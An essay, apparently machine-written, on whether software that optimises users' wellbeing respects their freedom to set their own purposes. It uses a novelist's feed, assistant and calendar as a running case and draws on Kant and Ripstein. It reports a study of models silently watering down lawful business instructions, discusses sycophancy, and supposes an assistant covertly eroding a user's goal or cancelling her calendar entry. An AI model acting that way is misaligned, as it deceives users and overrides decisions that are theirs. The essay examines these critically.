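# Software that optimises users' wellbeing, and the limits set by their freedom to choose their own purposes

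## The question and the terms it needs

Recommender systems are programs that pick the few items each person sees from a very large catalogue, such as the posts in a feed, the next video or the top results in a shop's search. AI assistants similarly choose what to tell a person and how to put it. Most of this software is personalised, meaning that it uses records of a person's past behaviour to predict how that person will respond. It has mostly aimed for responses that earn money, such as clicks, viewing time and return visits. Some researchers and companies now propose to aim at the user's own good instead. A *welfare estimate* is the software's numerical prediction of how an item or a reply will affect a user's wellbeing, and *welfare-based personalisation* means using these estimates to choose what each user sees or reads. The *provider* is the company or body that runs the software and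 sets its aim. The question is whether a provider can act on welfare estimates and still respect people's freedom to choose their own purposes.

Take one user. Amira, a competent adult, writes a novel at night and sleeps five and a half hours. She reads posts about writing in a feed, talks her chapters over with an assistant, and keeps her writing sessions and a deadline in a calendar that the assistant can edit. One provider runs all of it. From her records the provider predicts that she would be more satisfied with her life if she wrote less and slept more. It could then do any of four things:

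- (a) rank posts about writing lower in her feed after 11 pm;
- (b) tell her openly what it predicts;
- (c) quietly shape the assistant's replies so that she loses interest in the deadline;
- (d) cancel the writing session in her calendar.

All four acts rest on the same estimate and the same kindly motive. If a good motive and a sound estimate were enough to justify an act, the four would be equally justified, and few people will feel that they are. Part of the reason is that finishing the novel is a *purpose* of Amira's, an end she has chosen and is taking steps towards. She may also wish she spoke Portuguese, but she has never tried to learn it, so a provider that hid Portuguese lessons from her would interfere with much less.

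### Engagement and welfare as targets

A recommender built for engagement learns from clicks, views and similar traces, and ranks highest whatever it predicts will produce more of them. This approach relies on behaviour to show what people want, which it does only in part. According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), these traces disproportionately reflect fast emotional reactions, so software trained on them learns what people react to better than what they would choose on reflection. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) reviews work by Anwar and Hardt, who formally separated what tempts users from what serves their long-term interests. They showed that a recommender can exploit the gap by steering people towards options that are highly engaging but not very satisfying.

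Assistants have their own version of the problem. Developers train them partly on ratings. People mark which of two candidate replies they prefer, and training makes replies of that kind more likely. This works when a rater can see at once whether the code runs. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that it works badly for advice about a marriage or a career, because the rater can only reward what pleases at the end of the turn. One predictable result is sycophancy, meaning unjustified agreement with whatever the user already thinks. *Position* calls for every provider to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that developers optimise for long-term wellbeing and test against delayed outcomes such as regret and progress towards goals. The mode would follow the example of mentors, coaches and therapists, whom people trust because they will say unwelcome things.

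Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) make a similar call in *The 2nd Workshop on Human-Centered Recommender Systems*, asking researchers to move from optimising engagement to designing systems that benefit people. Companies have taken up the language too. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI puts whether users did what they came for above time spent, and adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company also tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, which is still a measure of engagement. In *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith say Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friend adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion.

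Suppose Amira opens three posts at 11:40 pm about how to pace a second act. A ranker that optimises engagement becomes more likely to show her a fourth. One that optimises her welfare may classify the same three taps as a symptom of a habit that keeps her awake, and show her no more. For a person who scrolls until 2 am and hates it, that is probably an improvement. But it also allows the provider to count what a user does as a mistake, whereas under an engagement target, however crude or exploitative, what she does always counts in favour of giving her more of it.

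The two targets are also hard to separate cleanly. Economists have long treated wellbeing as the satisfaction of preferences, which they infer from people's choices. On that view, a click is a small piece of evidence about welfare. In a large field experiment that *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations* reviews, Donnelly and colleagues estimated that personalised rankings gave shoppers substantial but uneven gains over a uniform list of bestsellers. Ordinary personalisation can therefore improve wellbeing by one respectable measure. Critics of engagement have to argue either that clicks reveal the wrong preferences or that wellbeing is something other than getting what one prefers.

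### What would make Amira better off

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families, which lead to different conclusions about Amira. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry gives the standard account of each family.

For a hedonist, wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their intensity and duration, so a follower of his would weigh Amira's absorbed hours at the desk against her grey mornings, across her whole life, and would side with the provider if the mornings outweighed the hours. John Stuart Mill held that some pleasures are better in quality than others, which would favour writing the novel, but critics reply that this lets in a value other than pleasure. No hedonist can value the novel itself, apart from the pleasure and pain it brings. Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that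 would give a person any experience she liked for life, including that of writing a great novel, without her being able to tell that she was writing nothing. He thought it would be a big mistake to plug in, because people want to do things as well as to feel as if they were doing them. Hedonists can answer that we may hold this conviction because it brings us pleasure. If the assistant's replies left Amira rested, cheerful and indifferent to her deadline, a simple hedonist would count that as a gain with no loss.

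Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, and Amira wants a written novel, which the machine cannot supply. The theory has several versions, with different implications for what she should do. If only current desires count, she should stay up tonight, but by the same reasoning anyone with a bad impulse should act on it. A global version gives priority to desires about the shape of a whole life. If Amira's desire to be a novelist is of this kind, short nights are a sacrifice she makes for it. An informed version counts what she would want if she knew the relevant facts, including those about sleep. Providers may well find this version appealing, since a welfare estimate looks like one more relevant fact.

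However, the informed version of desire theory, as the encyclopedia states it, counts only desires that the person actually has. Suppose a fully informed Amira would want eight hours of sleep, but the actual Amira wants to finish a chapter. Giving her eight hours of sleep satisfies none of her desires, so on this theory it does her no good. Anyone who insists that it does her good has abandoned desire theory for the view that some things are good for people whether or not they want them.

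In the third family, objective-list theorists name goods such as knowledge and friendship. The psychologist Martin Seligman's list consists of positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. A novel is an accomplishment even if writing it leaves the author tired and cross. Health, if it belongs on the list, counts against writing the novel, and a bare list doesn't show how to weigh the two. Some theorists add autonomy itself, in the sense of living one's own life reflectively and for oneself. A provider that accepts their list has to count its own interference as a harm when it calculates a user's wellbeing. Others say that a listed good benefits a person only when she also enjoys it or wants it, so Amira's own attitudes matter again.

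The provider's prediction was about satisfaction with life, which psychologists measure by asking people. That measure already favours one view of wellbeing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many researchers who use such measures assume that a life goes well to the extent that the person is contented with it. Someone who thinks accomplishment is what makes a life go well could accept the estimate and still deny that Amira would be better off. A broader definition does not remove the difficulty. Anderson and colleagues want developers to measure both sustained progress towards goals and improved self-regulation, among other outcomes. The novel counts as the first, and an earlier bedtime arguably counts as the second.

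Even the right theory of wellbeing, correctly applied, would not settle what a provider may do to promote it. A person can consistently hold a very demanding view of what makes lives go well and also hold that nobody may impose it on a competent adult. On some readings, this was roughly Mill's position. Such imposition is usually called *paternalism*, which means substituting one's own judgement for a competent person's, for that person's good, in a matter that is hers to decide. So even if a provider shows that Amira would be better off asleep, it still needs to show that it may intervene.

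### Three things called autonomy

Providers mostly accept this, at least in what they publish. Askell and Carlsmith list a user's right to make decisions within her own life and purview alongside concern for her long-term flourishing, and ask Claude to balance the two without being paternalistic. Amira's bedtime falls under both. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, announced a reorganised public description of how the company wants its models to behave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage directly relevant to Amira's case, under which a model may point out that a user might later regret an angry email, but should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

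*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) goes further in the welfarist direction and argues that human flourishing should become a technical target. Its authors include members of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper too distinguishes guidance that users authorise, to bring their immediate actions into line with their higher-order goals, from goals that somebody else defines or enforces for them.

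Models do not always behave as the documents require. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 language models 145 clear, lawful business requests and counted how often a model weakened or altered the instructions without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 did it in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, against 5.8% for the other thirteen models together. Anthropic's constitution lists watered-down help without explanation as a fault. The requests concerned payment terms and personnel policies, where the user can check the draft for changes, but a user has no such record of an interest that has faded. The figures do not measure how often assistants change what people care about, but they show that models in current use substitute their own judgement for the user's without saying so. This makes the quiet treatment of Amira's deadline a more plausible case.

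Everyone in this debate favours autonomy, but the word has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) reports that the philosopher Joel Feinberg identified four: the capacity for self-government, the actual condition of self-government, a personal ideal, and a set of rights. Three senses matter most for software that acts on estimates of users' welfare, and they do not match Feinberg's four one to one.

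One sense of autonomy is *governing oneself by reasons*. A person who is autonomous in this way can notice the reasons for and against an action, weigh them, and act accordingly. Most adults qualify, and any sensible account must count them, because this basic form of autonomy protects them from unchecked paternalism. But a person can qualify in general and still fail in one part of life, as some smokers do with cigarettes. A provider might say the same of Amira after midnight. Her calendar is evidence against this, because she schedules the sessions in advance and keeps to the schedule, which people acting compulsively don't usually do.

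A second sense is *feeling one's actions as one's own*. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt explained it by levels of desire. A person may want to write, and also want that desire to be the one that moves her. Psychologists measure a related idea. In self-determination theory, autonomy is a basic psychological need, and a scale called the Index of Autonomous Functioning scores people on how far their actions fit who they are, how much interest they take in their own experience, and how little others control them. In *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, Varshney (2020) proposes grading a recommender by averaging such scores over many users. This would give designers a number to track, but users can report only the influence they have noticed. The proposal also faces an old objection to Frankfurt, that manipulation can distort a person's approval of her desires as easily as the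 desires themselves.

*Independence*, the remaining sense, is a relation between people rather than a state of mind. Immanuel Kant made it the basis of his account of rights. A person is independent when nobody else decides how her *means* serve her purposes. Her means are whatever she is entitled to use: her body, abilities, property and accounts. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola, 2023) draws a related distinction between the capacities that make someone autonomous and the right to be treated as someone who makes choices about her own life. In its example, a misleading advertising campaign wrongs experienced users who see through it, even though it does not reduce their capacities. Kant's notion is narrower than that right because it concerns what a person may use, not every way of showing her respect.

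The four acts affect these three kinds of autonomy differently, so they may call for four different verdicts. Telling Amira what the provider predicts gives her a consideration that she can check, dispute or ignore. She may still feel nagged, and her score for felt ownership could drop on the same evening that she got better information to reason with. Ranking the posts lower changes her *context of choice*, the circumstances in which she chooses, and leaves her calendar, manuscript and plans as they were. Other people change her context of choice all the time without necessarily wronging her, but here she does not know that the provider has done it, or why.

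Shaping the replies acts on Amira's purpose itself. If it succeeds, she will sincerely say that she dropped the deadline because she stopped caring about it. She keeps her sense of ownership, but her capacity to weigh reasons played no part in the change. It is harder to say whether she has also lost independence, since nobody has touched anything that belongs to her.

Cancelling the session has nearly the opposite effect. Amira's judgement is as good as before, and she wants the novel as much as ever, probably more once she has seen the gap in her calendar. But the provider has decided what her calendar is for. If she had asked it last week to delete any session that ran past midnight, the same deletion would have carried out her own decision.

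## How software turns wellbeing into something it can optimise

Before a provider can act for Amira's good, its software needs a number to represent it. The software works in five steps. It collects signals about her, uses them to estimate her welfare, combines the estimate with the provider's other aims into an objective, picks the items or reply that score best, and learns from what she does next. Most of this is ordinary engineering. But choices as small as the wording of a survey question, or the hour at which the provider asks it, can decide what counts as good for her.

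### Signals and estimates

Most of the signals come from users' behaviour. *Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the large platforms converged on dwell time, completion, shares and comments as their main evidence of what people prefer. Users generate this data in huge quantities with no extra effort. It is weak evidence of wellbeing, so providers also survey users. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, five of which already used "item-level" surveys, which ask about a single post or video. "User-level" surveys ask about a person's overall experience or attitudes, including wellbeing.

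Few viewers answer the satisfaction survey on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A viewer who has watched seven seconds or half of a video may see the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" and can tap satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. Kuaishou shows the question on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those produce a tap, which is less than one answer for every 10,000 views.

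Providers therefore train a model to predict the answers that everyone else would have given. Amira's welfare estimate then rests mostly on what other people who behave somewhat like her said about similar items. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes such a model for Reels, Facebook's short videos. Randomly chosen viewers rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests, and Meta reduces the ratings to two classes and trains a small model to predict them. When the model predicts a match, it is right 63.2% of the time, compared with 48.3% for the rule of thumb it replaced. One platform at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in what people say. Such predictions can improve a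 feed on average across millions of users, but they are weak evidence about Amira's welfare on a particular night.

Two other kinds of signal, mood and later follow-ups, matter more for assistants. Software can try to infer mood from what a person types. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was developing tools to detect signs of mental or emotional distress, and Anderson and colleagues want assistants to watch for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance or disrupted sleep. For follow-ups, Anderson and colleagues suggest that users who opt in answer questions days or weeks after a conversation, and that researchers use established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale or the PERMA Profiler, which covers the five goods on Seligman's list. Follow-ups come closest to measuring what people ordinarily mean by wellbeing, but they are slow to collect.

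### The scoring rule

Once the provider has a welfare estimate W, the simplest way to use it is to add it to the prediction it already has:

score = p + λW

Here p is the predicted chance that Amira engages with an item, and λ is the weight the provider puts on her welfare. The formula has the same basic shape as real rankers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the core of a real ranker is typically a weighted sum of predictions, often with hundreds of additional terms and adjustments.

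Suppose that it is 11:40 pm and the provider has three items for the top of Amira's feed, with these invented values:

| Item | p | W | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision clinic for novelists | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Sleep guide | 0.10 | +0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Comedy clip | 0.40 | −0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

With no weight on welfare, the order is clip, clinic, guide. At λ = 1, the order is reversed. At that weight, a gain of 0.10 in W makes up for a loss of ten percentage points in the chance of engagement. The provider has to choose the weight, because it can't work out the correct one from any amount of data about Amira.

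As λ rises between those two settings, the guide ranks above the clinic from λ ≈ 0.57 and above the clip from λ = 0.60, while the clinic ranks above the clip only from λ ≈ 0.67. The revision clinic therefore never ranks first, whatever weight the provider puts on her welfare, even though it is the only one of the three that would help her finish the novel.

Amira has decided to finish her book, but the formula has no term for that purpose. Her purpose affects p indirectly, because a novelist is more likely to open a post about revision, but p could also be 0.30 for someone who reads such posts to put off going to bed. It could also affect W if the provider counted accomplishment as part of wellbeing. W would then include the provider's guess at how much good finishing the book would do her, which enough extra sleep could outweigh.

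Prediction error also affects what the weight λ should be. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) analyses how a recommender should weight behaviours such as clicks, likes and shares. The recommender serves users best by favouring behaviours that reliably indicate value and that it can predict with little error. On a dataset of about 70 million links shared on Facebook, weights chosen this way delivered more value to users than weights that ignored the error, and reduced misinformation. Survey answers plausibly indicate value better than clicks do, but they are so sparse that they are hard to predict accurately. This gives even a provider that cares only about its users some reason to keep λ modest.

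### How platforms use survey signals now

Meta's survey model for Reels adds one input to the final ranking formula, which gives videos with high predicted interest what the company calls a "modest boost". In tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%. Meta counts the deployments as successes because they improved retention, the rate at which people keep using the product. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, updated in June 2026, lists ten significant predictions behind the ranking, all about something the viewer does, such as watching to the end, moving on to the next reel or hiding one.

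Meta describes over 100 prediction models for Facebook's main feed. One is trained on survey answers to predict whether a person will find a post "worth your time". Meta groups the models by how well they indicate value, and this one is below the top group, which mostly predicts clicking, sharing and viewing. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, the company looks for "relevant and valuable" content by selecting what people are most likely to engage with.

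YouTube has changed its recommender's target more than once. According to its 2021 history of the system, YouTube began using viewing time as well as clicks in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. It later introduced "valued watchtime", which counts only time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars out of five. A model predicts ratings for viewers who give none, and YouTube checks its predictions against some real ratings withheld from training. The company's current guidance for creators says the algorithm aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction.

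Pinterest uses the language of wellbeing most directly. Fortune (2025) reported that its chief executive, Bill Ready, decided to put users' long-term wellbeing ahead of short-term engagement even if the share price fell. He now argues that "there's a good business in positivity".

The surveys that Meta, YouTube and Kuaishou describe cover videos and posts, not how a person's life is going. Amira's provider goes a little further than they report, by predicting her satisfaction with life. The survey, the model that fills in missing answers and the weighted sum already run at scale, and a provider that wanted to optimise life satisfaction could keep all three and change the survey question.

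### Feedback

The recommender uses what people do after each ranking as new data, which can undo an intervention. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that tried to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 am, it raised the ranking of brief videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest, but only for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, these users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%, and their engagement stayed higher for weeks afterwards.

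Luo and colleagues explain this by what the recommender learned. It had been showing some users less celebrity content than they would have liked, and because it rarely showed them any, it had little data on their interest. The campaign exposed that interest, and after later updates the recommender showed them more. The random assignment makes the rise itself hard to dispute, while the explanation rests on patterns in the platform's logs, which fit it well. If Amira watches her sleep guide because she likes the presenter, p could likewise rise for everything else he has made.

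A provider also needs to know whether W tracks wellbeing at all, and it can seldom learn this from ordinary experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically shift broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. By the usual formula, an experiment needs roughly 6,300 respondents in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and 25 times as many to detect an effect a fifth as large.

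*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) re-ranked Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for six months in an experiment with 9,386 people. It found a small fall in political hostility and no effect on wellbeing, the outcome that W is supposed to predict. Most of the rankings were designed to reduce polarisation, so the experiment did not test welfare-based personalisation. But it shows that a large and unusually long study can change what people see without finding any effect on their wellbeing.

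### Training an assistant

An assistant writes its replies instead of picking them from a catalogue, so its developers build in the objective through training. Raters choose between pairs of replies, and a separate reward model learns from their choices to give each reply a score r, such that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is σ(r_A − r_B). The function σ converts the difference between the scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training then adjusts the assistant towards replies with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Li and colleagues adapted a variant of this method to train Kuaishou's ranker on survey answers.

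Suppose Amira sends the assistant a chapter at midnight. One possible reply praises it and offers to sketch the next scene. Another points out that the chapter repeats the previous one and suggests looking at it again tomorrow. The rater sees only this exchange, and the first reply is more pleasant to read. If raters even slightly prefer such replies, training makes the assistant more likely to give them across millions of conversations.

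Anderson and colleagues describe this as a credit assignment problem. Developers rarely observe the outcomes that matter, which arrive late, so they train on whatever signal is plentiful. In the paper's example, a person keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals, and each time the assistant says that the other person is probably busy. No single answer is wrong, but over several weeks the answers can delay an honest look at the situation. A method that rates each reply separately never penalises them.

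They propose three signals with a longer horizon, at rising cost:

- **Per-turn behavioural markers.** Developers score each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing. A reply might help the user tolerate uncertainty, invite her to take another person's perspective, or offer support without endorsing her account of events. Scoring is cheap, but someone still has to establish that these features lead to better outcomes.
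- **Models that predict how a conversation will turn out.** Such a model reads an unfinished conversation and estimates its eventual outcome. If the estimate rises from 0.40 to 0.55 after a reply, the reply earns 0.15. In the simplest version these rewards add up to the last estimate minus the first, so the assistant gains nothing by taking a roundabout path to the same end.
- **Comparison of whole conversations.** Developers prefer conversations that end in less regret or greater clarity over those that leave the user wishing she had seen the problem sooner. This avoids having to credit individual replies, but it requires outcome labels gathered over time.

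The second signal helps to decide which reply deserves credit, but as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, developers must first specify what a good outcome is. Regret is an awkward measure for Amira, who may regret the lost sleep in March and the unfinished book in December. If the assistant's replies had weakened her interest in the novel without her noticing, she might report no regret, and the conversation would count as a success. To guard against this, Anderson and colleagues would treat manipulation as a separate failure with its own explicit limit, alongside distinct targets for truthfulness and the user's agency, though this depends on how well developers can detect manipulation.

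### Inferring what a person is after

If purposes are missing from the formula, software might try to infer them. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, built a system that does something close to this using chat logs or screenshots of a person's computer use. A language model first records plain observations of what the person did. A reasoning model then groups observations that recur or conflict, and proposes a motive for each group. The system then groups these proposals in turn, so later conclusions draw on longer stretches of the person's life.

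The same behaviour can suggest different motives. In the researchers' example, juggling administrative tasks suggests a tendency to overcommit if the person also volunteers for extra duties, but "productive procrastination" if they have urgent work unfinished.

The researchers collected 174 ratings of the output on a scale from −3 to 3. The inferences averaged 1.17 for depth, compared with −0.37 for an earlier method, but scored lower for accuracy, at 1.30 compared with 1.72. The researchers then built Dawn, an agent that uses the inferences to decide what to do for a person, and let it observe 12 people for at least four days each. Participants rated its proposed actions significantly better at addressing their underlying needs, and just as useful in the moment. The trial was small, but it suggests that such a system can find something useful that a record of clicks leaves out.

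Such a system might infer that Amira is determined to become a novelist. The provider could then add a term for that purpose, and the revision clinic might finally reach the top of her feed. The system might instead infer that she writes at night to avoid thinking about a job she dislikes. The same logs could support both readings, and the provider would treat her very differently depending on which one it adopted. Zhao and colleagues justify inference by arguing that people often struggle to put their needs into words, even when asked. This is a good reason to infer a motive that is obscure to the person who has it, but Amira's purpose is already in her calendar, with a deadline.

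### Where choices of value enter

Survey results depend on the wording of the question and the answers on offer. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms often get significantly different answers when they ask whether someone likes a post and whether the post is good for the world. Most answers on five-point scales are fours and fives, so YouTube has offered options running from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Staff can also try different wordings until they find an innocuous question whose answers justify a more controversial decision to demote content. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers tracked its existing measures of misinformation. Amira's provider could get a negative W by asking whether a post left her rested, and a positive one by asking whether it was worth staying up for.

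*The period.* Kuaishou's researchers chose to measure immediate satisfaction, on the theory that the best evidence of how good an experience is comes from asking the person directly. Measuring after a different interval can reverse a result. Cunningham and colleagues recount that when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. W can reverse in the same way. If the provider asks Amira about the comedy clip while she is still laughing, W might be +0.20, and at λ = 1 the clip would score 0.60 and come first. The −0.25 in the table might be what she would report the next morning.

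Software that optimises wellbeing needs a standard for it, and someone has to set that standard. YouTube acknowledges that some people are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but it demotes them anyway, relying on trained evaluators and, for health, on certified experts. It is much less clear who would be an expert on whether a novel is worth a year of tired mornings than on the shape of the Earth. Laukkonen and colleagues count health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships as parts of flourishing. They warn that a system can contain hidden assumptions about how to weigh these goods, and that the resulting pressure can look like benevolence.

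Nearly all the signals software uses to measure wellbeing come from people while they are using the product, so they don't show what those people would otherwise be doing. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The longer break modestly reduced loneliness, and the difference remained two weeks after people started using AI again. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity. Without it, they asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have delegated to AI, and spent more time socialising.

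The amount of use is a poor measure of such effects. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users, found that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude. These are correlations, and people who are doing well may approach AI differently. Still, a provider that counted Amira's hours with the assistant would learn little about what those hours had replaced. If the assistant's comments on her chapters became so good that she stopped sending the chapters to a friend who also writes, she might rate the assistant more highly and return to it more often.

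## What Kant's right to independence protects

Kant's account of rights is based on who decides what a person's means are used for. Someone can therefore accept that Amira would have slept better with the writing session cancelled and still object to the cancellation on Kant's grounds.

In the *Doctrine of Right*, the part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that deals with law and the state, Kant holds that people have only one innate right, the right to freedom. They acquire their other rights by doing something, such as buying a desk or signing a contract. He defines freedom as "independence from being constrained by another's choice", provided that each person's independence can coexist with everyone else's under a universal law (6:237, the volume and page in the standard German edition). Nobody can therefore claim an independence that she would deny to others.

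Much of the modern discussion starts from Arthur Ripstein's article *Authority and Coercion* (2004) and his book *Force and Freedom* (2009). On Ripstein's reading, only other people can take away a person's independence. If a landslide blocks the road to Amira's desk, she can do less, but she is not subject to anyone. She would be subject to someone if she needed that person's permission to use what is hers, or if that person could use it without her permission. Even a slave with a benevolent master and plenty of options is unfree in this sense, because the options last only as long as the master allows them.

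### Purposes need means

Kant separates choosing from wishing. A person can wish for anything, even, in Ripstein's example, to go to the moon and be back for dinner. To choose something, she must believe she has or can get the means to bring it about, and she must take some step towards it. This is why the novel is one of Amira's purposes but speaking Portuguese is not.

Whoever controls a person's means therefore has some control over what her purposes can be. Ripstein claims that a person who sets her own purposes must have some means fully at her disposal. He does not claim that people are entitled to whatever their plans require, and everyone lacks the means for something. If Amira were in chains, she could still imagine writing a novel, but she could do nothing towards it. If she could write only when somebody else approved, that person would decide whether writing the novel could be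 one of her purposes.

These means are a person's own powers, which she has from birth, and her property. She may use them for whatever she likes and keep other people from using them, whether or not she has plans for them. Someone who damages something of hers that she never uses still takes from her the decision about how to use it.

The right to independence does not depend on how well a person fares. Allen Wood calls it purely formal in his review of *Force and Freedom*, and the equality it involves is not an equal share of any benefit. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart suggested that if people had armoured shells, like giant land crabs, and could draw their food from the air, they would have no law against battery or murder. Ripstein replies that such people might seldom be tempted to trespass on each other, but would still do wrong if they did, because they would be using one another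 for ends they did not share.

On Kant's account, the right to independence limits which acts the provider may consider, so it is hard to fit into the formula a ranker uses to pick items, score = p + λW. If independence were another term in the sum, a large enough gain in predicted wellbeing (W) would outweigh it.

The provider's motive is also irrelevant to whether it violates this right. Messina (2025), in *Two Conceptions of Freedom in Kant's Political Philosophy*, cites Kant's remark that I leave another person free so long as no outer action of mine impairs her freedom, even if I am indifferent to it or would like to infringe it. If a bad motive alone does not violate the right, a good motive does not excuse an action that does. A provider that cancels Amira's session to help her sleep therefore commits the same wrong against her as one that cancels it to keep her scrolling.

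### The last quart of milk

If freedom meant achieving one's purposes without hindrance from others, people's freedoms would constantly conflict. A theory of justice would then have to use some value other than liberty to decide which liberties matter most. Ripstein traces this objection to Samuel Taylor Coleridge and says many have thought it "devastating". Wright (2022) explains in *Kantian Freedom as "Purposiveness"* how Ripstein's book tries to answer it.

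Ripstein distinguishes a person's purposes from her *purposiveness*, which is her capacity to choose what to use her means for. Other people often frustrate Amira's purposes. They may buy the last quart of milk, stand where she had hoped to stand, or make plans with the friend she had hoped to see. Each of these changes her context of choice and makes her means useless for one purpose. But she still has her money, her body and her time, and still decides what to do with them. Everyone can have this kind of freedom at once, which is how Ripstein hopes to escape the objection.

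In another of his examples, a neighbour's dilapidated garage shades the patch where you grow porcini mushrooms. If he pulls it down, he harms you but does not wrong you, because you still have your yard and never had a right to the shade. Such a right would let you make him use his land to suit your mushrooms, so he would no longer decide what his land is for.

Much of what could go wrong with Amira's novel is of this kind. A rival may publish a book with the same plot, or the café where she writes on Sundays may close. Ripstein also says that people may refuse to work with someone. An assistant that openly declined to discuss chapters after midnight would therefore not violate her independence, unless the provider had promised her the service.

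### Injuring and usurping

According to *Force and Freedom*, there are exactly two ways to violate someone's purposiveness. One is to injure her powers, by damaging or restraining them. If you break her fingers or cuff her hands, she cannot choose to play the piano. The other is to *usurp* her powers, by using them for purposes she has not set.

Ripstein's earlier article contains two clear examples of use without harm. In one, you tie a balloon to a sleeping man's toe and take it off before he wakes. In the other, you let yourself into someone's home while she is out, eat your own food at her table and clean up afterwards. Nobody is worse off, but you have used another person's body or home for a purpose that person does not share.

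In a third case, which Wright takes from the book, a dentist secretly fluoridates the teeth of a patient who campaigns against fluoridation. This does her no apparent harm and may well do her good, but he still wrongs her because he has made a decision about her teeth that was hers to make. Ripstein concludes that usurping is the more basic of the two wrongs. Even a broken finger is a wrong mainly because the victim did not choose it, and only secondarily because of the damage.

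The dentist's act resembles welfare-based personalisation at its best, because he has a sound estimate of the benefit and presumably means well, but also at its most troubling, because he keeps quiet about it. Someone who cares only about consequences could still condemn him because patients who found out would stop trusting dentists. But that objection depends on the chance of discovery, which a careful dentist could reduce, and it is hard to believe that the patient's complaint gets weaker as the dentist gets better at hiding what he does.

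The analogy holds best for the cancelled session. If the calendar is Amira's, the provider has made it serve a bedtime she has not chosen. She can retype the entry in ten seconds, so the harm is trivial, but the provider has still wronged her. The analogy is weaker for the feed and the replies. The teeth the dentist treated clearly belonged to the patient, but a feed is not obviously the user's property, and the words of a reply are even less so. Ripstein notes a similar difficulty about advertising and religious indoctrination. He suggests that people argue over whether these interfere with freedom because they disagree about whether such practices make someone pursue ends she has not set for herself.

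### What others may enforce

Kant divides duties into duties of right, which others may enforce, and duties of virtue, which they may not. Duties of right concern outward conduct, such as paying a debt or keeping off someone's land. A duty of virtue is a duty to have a certain end, such as other people's happiness. Kant writes that others can force me to do things that serve an end, but only I can make something my end (6:381), so no one else can enforce a duty of virtue.

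Force can protect a duty of right because it can undo or prevent the wrong itself. Kant calls this hindering a hindrance to freedom. If I take your coat by an honest mistake, you may take it back even if I still believe it is mine. Ripstein says you get it back because it is your coat, so you need not show that this will teach me to be more careful. Someone who profits from another's property must also hand over the profit, even if the owner lost nothing. Ripstein's example, for which he cites a Kentucky case, is a landowner who leads tourists through his own caves and on into those under his neighbour's land. Amira could likewise put her session back and lock the assistant out of the calendar without proving that anyone acted in bad faith or that she had a bad night.

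The provider's concern for Amira's sleep is a matter of virtue. The people who run it may have a duty to care about her happiness, but caring about her gives them no power over her calendar. Even if Amira owed it to herself to look after her health, nobody else would be entitled to enforce that duty. Respecting her rights is also not enough to treat her well. An assistant could leave everything she owns alone and still be preachy, cold or flattering, and nothing in Kant's account of right would forbid this.

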